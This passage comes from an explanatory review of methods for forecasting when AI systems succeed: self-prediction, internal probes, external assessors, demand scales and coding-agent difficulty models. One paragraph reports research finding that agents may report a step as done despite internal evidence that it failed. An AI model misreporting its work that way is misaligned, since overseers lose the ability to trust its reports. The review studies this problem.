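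Tests of whether models can predict their own behaviour, not just their correctness, have also had mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about their own behaviour and about each other's, and found no advantage for self-prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of its answer helps predict its behaviour more than an explanation from an unrelated model that gave the same answer. Some of the models could draw on private reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 family, which had none.

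### A model that always answers yes

A model can also contain information about correctness that its answers don't show. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half were valid, and the other half each contained one change that made them invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, so it was right 50% of the time and its answers gave no information about which conclusions were valid.

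Behind each answer are two scores, one for "yes" and one for "no", and the model gives whichever answer scores higher. The margin $m$ is the difference between them:

$$m=z_{\text{yes}}-z_{\text{no}}$$

The margin was positive for all 1,200 conclusions but usually larger for valid ones, and ranking conclusions by margin placed valid above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. For example, if valid conclusions typically had a margin of 4 and invalid ones 2, the model would answer "yes" to both, but a cutoff of 3 would separate them.

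Villuri and colleagues fitted such a cutoff on 29 of the 30 logical structures in their data and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every structure. The cutoff was about 2.9 and raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Temperature scaling could not have raised accuracy, because it never changes the answer. Including four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as the cutoff. It moved the average margin to nearly zero and raised accuracy to 82%, but changed the ranking of the conclusions much less.

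A probe on the model's activations had an AUROC of 0.964, so some information was lost between the activations and the output scores. The loss was much smaller in larger models:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted cutoff | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

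The 8-billion-parameter model's written answers were less accurate than the smaller model's because 113 of its replies contained neither "yes" nor "no". Reading the margin also avoids this problem.

Comparing the probe with the margin shows how a model's poor answers might be fixed. If the margin ranks well, a new cutoff is enough. If only the probe ranks well, the fix requires access to the activations. If neither does, there may be no signal to recover. Villuri and colleagues found the last two cases in a task where the small model checked the final position of an ant after a series of moves. With two or three moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.59 and the probe 0.70. With four to six moves, both were close to guessing, at 0.54 for the margin and 0.58 for the probe.

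Some of the signal in the logic task came from the wording of the conclusions rather than from checking them. A probe without access to the premises still had an AUROC of 0.82. The problem was worse when the models wrote the conclusions themselves. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for probes. The models' wrong conclusions were often fragments, which anyone could recognise without looking inside the model.

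### What activations add to the output

A probe's score by itself doesn't show how much its user gains from access to the model's activations. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a probe reading a model's activations before it writes any code predicted whether the code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.88. Prompt length alone reached 0.66, but it is a weak baseline for measuring what the activations add.

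Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much activations added to a much stronger baseline, which combined the text of the question and reply, token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. When Qwen2.5-7B had to recall the identifiers of known security weaknesses and attack techniques, its activations alone detected invented identifiers with an AUROC of 0.944. The baseline already reached 0.989, and adding activations raised this only to 0.991. Activations helped more on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, where they raised the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.769 to 0.808.

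In other comparisons, too, much of a probe's signal was available from sources other than the model's activations. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) found that controlling for a model's confidence in its output removed 60% of the probe signal on average across 14 models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations improved accuracy in predicting correctness by at most about three percentage points over prompt features.

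The gap between a model's internal information and its output can be wider in agents. *Claim Laundering* (2026) tested whether models that choose an agent's next action can tell if its last action took effect. Probes on open models detected this with AUROCs between 0.77 and 1.00, but the models' output scores didn't reliably reflect it and tended to match the written record instead. An agent may therefore report a step as done despite internal evidence that it failed.

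### Privileged or merely unreported?

The small yes-saying model contained information about which conclusions were valid that its answers did not reflect, but this information was also available to other models. Whether a conclusion follows from its premises does not depend on which model judges it, and the 4-billion-parameter model's output scores ranked the conclusions better than any probe on the small model did. Finding a correctness signal inside a model is therefore not evidence that the model is the best judge of its own answers. The signal would have to predict correctness better than a capable outside model can from the same question and reply.

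By this stricter test, the results of Xiao and colleagues and of Ashuach and colleagues are compatible, because an advantage of 0.02 or 0.03 in AUROC on a fifth of the questions would hardly show in a test on all the questions. For predicting success on an ordinary mix of questions, the predictor's ability and the records it learned from matter far more than whether it is predicting itself. The private signal could matter more to someone choosing between two models for a factual question, because the choice only affects the result when one model would be right and the other wrong. However, the probes performed close to chance on those questions.

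Outside information is also needed to use a model's unreported knowledge. The small model's margins contained most of the information needed to judge the conclusions, but they didn't show where to put the cutoff. Villuri and colleagues got the same 81% accuracy without marked examples by placing the cutoff at the median margin, which requires knowing that half of the conclusions are valid. Training on past results can provide such information for a model's self-estimates as easily as for an external predictor. The large models that Xiao and colleagues trained on the models' own records had ECEs below 0.03, whereas Llama3-70B's untrained confidence had an ECE of 0.20.

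A generalised correctness model could also use a private signal by taking the subject system's activations as an extra input. The small gains that Li, Ma and Wang measured suggest that this would help most where the text contains little information about whether the answer is correct. It would require access to the subject system's weights, so only the developers of the much stronger hosted models of 2026 could try it on them. Xiao and colleagues and Ashuach and colleagues tested open models with at most 72 billion parameters.

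## How do external predictors work for any kind of system?

The simplest external predictor uses one fact about a task, which is how long it would take a person. Suppose the engineer's records show that her coding agent completes half of the tasks that take a programmer one hour. Suppose also that every doubling of this time lowers the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 0.6. With $t$ for the time a task takes a person and $h$ for the time at which the agent succeeds half the time,

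$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{0.6\log_2(t/h)}}$$

A four-hour task is two doublings longer than a one-hour task, so the exponent is 1.2 and the chance of success is 1/(1 + 3.32), or 23%. A 15-minute task has a 77% chance. The engineer can skip her check only when the chance of success is above 90%, which on this curve means tasks a person could finish in under five minutes.

The curve is a special case of item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams. Its simplest version gives every test-taker $s$ an ability $\theta_s$ and every problem $i$ a difficulty $\beta_i$:

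$$P(\text{success})=\sigma(\theta_s-\beta_i),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Setting the ability to $0.6\log_2 h$ and the difficulty to $0.6\log_2 t$ gives the time curve. Some evidence supports this choice. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that Liu and colleagues estimated task difficulty from AI systems' results and found that it rises linearly with the logarithm of human completion time.

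The time curve gives every one-hour task the same forecast, though, and it only works if someone knows how long the task would take. An assessor can use many more features than task length.

### Building an assessor

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues introduced assessors in 2022. Building one takes five steps:

1. Run one or more subject systems on many tasks and record whether each run succeeded.
2. Describe every task by features that are available before the run, such as the length of the instructions, the number of files involved, or an embedding (a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text).
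3. If the records cover several systems, describe each system too, for example by its name, its size or its results on a few standard tasks.
4. Fit a probabilistic classifier, such as logistic regression or boosted trees, that predicts success from these features.
5. Test it on cases that it did not see in training. The test is harder if it uses whole kinds of tasks, or systems, that are missing from the training records.

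The subject system doesn't have to output a probability, or even an answer that is simply right or wrong. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) gives the example of a model that estimates how much energy households use. An assessor predicts the squared error of each estimate, and the energy company gives advice only to households for which the assessor predicts a small error.

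In experiments on tabular data, assessors often predicted squared errors better if they learned to predict a compressed version of the error and converted it back, instead of learning to predict squared errors directly. On the compressed scale, an average error counts as 0.5 and no error can count as more than 1. An error ten times the average therefore counts about twice as much as an average one, whereas squaring would make it count 100 times as much. Compression thus reduces the influence of a few extreme errors that no assessor could have foreseen.

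### Unpredictability and the validity envelope

A poor forecast may mean that the subject system is erratic or that the predictor is weak. Zhou and colleagues therefore define unpredictability relative to a family of predictors $\mathcal F_b$, limited by a budget $b$ of data, memory or computation. In the simplest case, where each use of the system is independent of earlier ones,

$$\mathbb Q=\min_{\hat p\in\mathcal F_b}\ \mathbb E\bigl[S\bigl(\hat p(v\mid i,s,u),\,v\bigr)\bigr]$$

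Here $i$ is the task, $s$ the system, $u$ the user and $v$ the outcome, and $S$ is a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. Unpredictability is the lowest expected score any predictor in the family can reach.

The six self-driving cars each complete 62.5% of their journeys. If the family contains only constant forecasts, the best Brier score for every car is 0.625 × 0.375, or 0.23. Logistic curves with one feature lower the score for two cars, one whose success depends on how winding the road is and one whose success depends on fog. Two more cars become predictable only when the curve uses both features. Curves this simple can't capture any pattern in the last two cars' results.

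A low score on new cases shows that a system is at least that predictable, but a high score might still fall with better features or a better classifier. The score can't always fall to zero. If a system succeeds at random 70% of the time, even a perfect predictor has a Brier score of 0.21.

A system that always fails has an unpredictability of zero, so Zhou and colleagues weigh predictability against how often the system succeeds. Simplifying a system doesn't reliably make its success easier to predict. A spam filter that calls every email harmless is as simple as possible, but a predictor has to recognise spam to predict which emails the filter gets wrong.

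An unreliable system can still be useful if people know when it works. Zhou and colleagues call the conditions under which it predictably works its validity envelope. They define this as the largest part of the distribution of tasks on which

$$\mathbb E[v]\ge\omega\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb E\bigl[S(\hat p,v)\bigr]\le\sigma$$

The first condition sets a minimum success rate, and the second sets a maximum forecasting error. A car's envelope might be straight roads in clear weather.

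Both conditions apply to averages, which can hide bad cases. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of small repairs and 50% of large ones. If the required success rate is 90%, that condition alone would allow one large repair for every eight small ones. Someone who decides case by case, like the engineer, should instead reject every task whose predicted chance of success is below her threshold.

### Game agents, language models and teams

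The Animal-AI Olympics was a competition in which agents searched for rewards in a simulated arena. Zhou and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Burnell and colleagues predicted whether each agent would complete each task:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The most common outcome, with certainty | 0.453 |
| The overall success rate | 0.248 |
| Each agent's own success rate | 0.176 |
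| Agent's identity and three task features | 0.154 |
| Agent's identity and all task features | 0.148 |

The three features were the size of the reward, its distance and its position along one axis, and they did nearly as well as the full set. Most of the improvement over predicting the overall success rate came from knowing which agent was playing. That helps someone choose an agent, but someone deciding which tasks to give an agent they already have benefits only from the task features, which lowered the score from 0.176 to 0.148.

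In 2022, Zhou and colleagues compared an assessor with the self-estimates of four GPT-3 models. The models had to put messy data, such as dates and names, into a standard format. The assessor was a random forest that used features of the input, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and the size and architecture of the model.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score, self-estimate | Brier score, assessor |
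|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, 350 million parameters | 52% | 0.122 | 0.144 |
| Babbage, 1.3 billion | 58% | 0.116 | 0.141 |
| Curie, 6.7 billion | 63% | 0.108 | 0.130 |
| Davinci, 175 billion | 69% | 0.096 | 0.125 |

The self-estimates were slightly better for every model, but they required running the model. Rejecting every input to which the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers, which raised accuracy on the remaining inputs from 55.2% to 69.2%. These figures imply that about 4% of the rejected inputs would have succeeded, so the assessor was miscalibrated when it gave each of them less than 1%.

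Assessors can also predict the results of whole groups of agents. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao et al., 2025) studied the Melting Pot contest, in which 23 teams entered agents that had to get along with other agents in 51 simulated social scenarios. The winning entry followed hand-written rules and produced no confidence estimates, but an external predictor needs only its scores.

Tešić and colleagues described each scenario by whether it called for seven things, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. They then compared three ordinary assessors with a measurement layout, a statistical model that infers an entry's abilities and predicts its score from them:

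$$\text{expected score}=\prod_{j=1}^{7}\bigl[(1-\delta_j)\,\rho+\delta_j\,\theta_j\bigr]$$

Here $\delta_j$ is 1 if the scenario makes demand $j$ and 0 otherwise, $\theta_j$ is the entry's ability to meet that demand, and $\rho$ is a base rate for absent demands. With a base rate of 0.95 and an ability of 0.4 for reciprocity, the expected score is 0.70 in a scenario with no demands and 0.29 in one that requires only reciprocity. Because the factors multiply, strength in one ability doesn't make up for weakness in another.

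Both kinds of predictor beat a constant forecast for most entries, but for several entries they explained little of the variation in scores. The test was also lenient, because the training data included other results from almost every test scenario. Each scenario contributed up to 16 rows of results, and the researchers split the data between training and testing by row rather than by scenario. The seven yes-or-no demands evidently left out much of what determines success.

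### Rating what a task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates every question on 18 scales of demand, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Cambridge Judge Business School announced this research when a later version appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, meaning how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or online, and volume, which grows with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need and is the only feature the time curve uses.

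A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options. The Sally-Anne test, for example, asks where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. On the scales, it might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o assigned the ratings from written instructions, with three example questions for each level. It rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample of the questions, and GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the levels they agreed on.

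The same ratings give each model an ability profile. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it answers half of the questions correctly, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest science questions would cut its accuracy from 62% to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand exceeds its ability on that scale.

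To make the forecasts, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained a random forest for each of 15 language models, using the 19 ratings as features. They compared these forests with two assessors that use the question's text. One was a random forest on averaged word embeddings, and the other was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success. The table gives AUROC, then ECE, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the accurate ones.

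| Test questions | 19 ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as the training data | 0.84 / 0.011 | 0.81 / 0.032 | 0.84 / 0.043 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 / 0.022 | 0.74 / 0.047 | 0.79 / 0.075 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 / 0.037 | 0.48 / 0.114 | 0.69 / 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model distinguished successes from failures as well as the ratings did. Its calibration error was larger, but post-hoc calibration could probably have removed most of it. The ratings' advantage on new benchmarks is more important, because recalibrating the text-based assessors' probabilities would not raise their AUROC. For GPT-4o, the assessor based on word embeddings had an AUROC of 0.40 on new benchmarks, so it tended to rank failures above successes. It had presumably learned which topics went with success in the old benchmarks, and the new ones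 didn't follow the same pattern.

Training the forest took four seconds on a laptop processor, while training the Llama model took 300 hours on a graphics processor. The four seconds don't include the ratings, which a capable language model has to produce for every new question before the forest can make a forecast. If the subject system is small, running it might take less compute than rating the question. Using fewer scales would reduce the compute needed for rating, and the six most informative scales did almost as well as all 19.

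The forecasts were weakest for the strongest model on new benchmarks, where they would now be most useful. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, compared with a drop from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions. o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, which leaves few failures to learn from, and today's models would leave even fewer. They propose extending the scales to level 10 and adding harder questions.

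Some failures don't come from a lack of ability at all. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, add propensities, such as a tendency to take risks. Suppose a model must choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. A reckless model picks the third and an overcautious one picks the first, so success requires a propensity $\theta$ between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$:

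$$P(\text{success})\;\propto\;\sigma\bigl(a(\theta-b_l)\bigr)\,\sigma\bigl(a(b_u-\theta)\bigr)$$

The constant $a$ sets how sharply success falls off at the limits. If there is no upper limit, the formula becomes the ordinary ability curve. Propensities measured on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and abilities and propensities together predicted success better than either did alone.

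*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) changes the scales so that their levels refer to the estimated share of the world's population that would succeed. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies such profiles to jobs.

### A new model from a hundred results

The random forests in the demand-scale study learned from each model's answers to thousands of questions. Repeating that for every new model takes a lot of computation. *100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) reduces this computation by reusing the results of older models.

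In one method, researchers choose about 100 reference questions that older models have already answered. They then train a single assessor on all the older models, describing each one by which reference questions it got right. To predict whether a new model will answer a new question correctly, they run the model on the reference questions and give the assessor the results, along with features of the new question. The most useful features were often measures of how similar the new question's embedding is to the embedding of each reference question. The assessor can then learn, for instance, that a model that failed several similar reference questions will probably fail the new one.

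They tested the method on two collections. In one, the assessor learned from older OpenAI models and predicted the success of four versions of GPT-4. In the other, it learned from models by various companies and predicted the success of models by Anthropic and Meta. On familiar kinds of questions, it was only slightly worse at telling successes from failures than assessors trained on the new model's own results, which numbered more than 26,000 answers per model in the first collection. Choosing the reference questions at random worked about as well as more elaborate selection methods, and using more than about 100 brought little improvement.

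Assessors mostly did poorly on kinds of questions they hadn't seen, such as causal reasoning, although arithmetic was an exception. On some of these, even assessors with thousands of the model's own results did badly, so a lack of data about the new model can't be the main reason. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that language models' success may be inherently hard to predict. The later results with demand ratings make weak features a more plausible explanation. With features that describe what a question requires, the AUROC was 0.75 on new benchmarks, so some of the pattern does carry over. But the two studies used different models and questions, so it's still unclear how much of the failure was due to the features.

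### Coding agents

A coding agent's scaffold is the program that gives its language model tools and instructions. Ge and colleagues estimate separate abilities for the model and the scaffold, $\theta_m$ and $\theta_s$, and add them:

$$P(\text{success})=\sigma(\theta_m+\theta_s-\beta_i)$$

They predict the difficulty $\beta_i$ of a new task from its embedding and from a language model's ratings of features such as how much specialised knowledge the task requires. The table shows the AUROC on new tasks from four benchmarks. The last column is an upper bound, obtained by estimating difficulty from all the agents' results, including the ones to be predicted.

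| Benchmark | Agent's average success rate only | Ratings of the problem statement | All task features | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| GSO (making programs faster) | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

The full set of features includes the tests and a correct solution. A benchmark designer has these, but the engineer doesn't, since she wouldn't need the agent if she had the solution. Her results would probably fall between the second and third columns. The first column shows that part of the AUROC comes from separating strong agents from weak ones, which doesn't help her choose tasks for the agent she has.

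When the whole benchmark was new, the best AUROC was 0.70 for SWE-bench Pro and 0.74 for GSO. The AUROC was 0.93 on SWE-bench Verified for a new combination of a known model and a known scaffold, on tasks that other agents had already attempted. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) studied 166 runs of coding agents. Its predictor had an AUROC of 0.92 within a run, but ranking the tasks by how many other runs had solved them did equally well, and knowing the agent added almost nothing to the ranking. Most of these high figures therefore depend on other agents' results for the same tasks, and there are no such results for the engineer's login fault because no agent has attempted it.

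Still, forecasts based only on the task can compete with those that use the agent's behaviour. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) notes that a forecast made before the run has an AUROC of 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified, which is within the range reported for predictors that use data from the run. Those predictors may get much of their score by recognising hard tasks, as Hathidara's trained agent did.

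Ge and colleagues also use their forecasts to make testing cheaper, since one full run of SWE-bench Verified costs about $350 to $500. They start with the predicted ability of a new combination and repeatedly choose the task whose predicted chance of success is closest to 50%, because its result is the most informative. Before any test, the predicted ability was as accurate as an estimate from about ten randomly chosen tasks, but the advantage had disappeared after about 40 tasks.

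Larger collections of results may improve forecasts for new tasks. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) combines results from 497 agents on 5,230 tasks in 17 benchmarks, including coding, web navigation and cybersecurity.

### How independent is an external predictor?

Zhou and colleagues' claim that external prediction suits any kind of AI holds up well for the systems being predicted. The same procedure worked, at least partly, for game agents, hand-written rules, language models and coding agents. But the predictor, or assessor, is itself a random forest, a boosted-tree model or a neural network, with the typical distortions of its own learning technique. Anyone who replaces self-estimates with an assessor is relying on a different trained model, and someone has to check its calibration too.

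For their main results, Pacchiardi and colleagues and Ge and colleagues report only AUROC, which doesn't provide such a check. The formula that Ge and colleagues use also treats the predicted difficulty as exact, which should make it overconfident. Suppose the agent's ability exceeds a task's predicted difficulty by 2, which gives an 88% chance of success. If the true difficulty is equally likely to be 2 higher or 2 lower, the chance is either 50% or 98%, which averages to 74%. A mapping fitted on held-out tasks could correct this, as it could for a self-estimate.

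An assessor also needs graded results, and it learns the grader's standard. If the engineer records a patch as a success whenever the tests pass, the assessor will predict only whether the tests pass. Ge and colleagues cite research showing that faulty tasks and tests can badly distort agents' measured performance, and an assessor would learn these errors too.

The method of Ge and colleagues also can't make forecasts for a model or scaffold that is missing from its records. Even two entries with the same model and scaffold names can differ in version or settings. When *Model or Scaffold?* predicted repeated runs of a combination it had already seen, its average error was 4.6 percentage points, but its intervals contained the actual success rate 58% of the time. After an update, the engineer would have to rerun her agent on a set of reference tasks to find out whether the old forecasts still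 apply.
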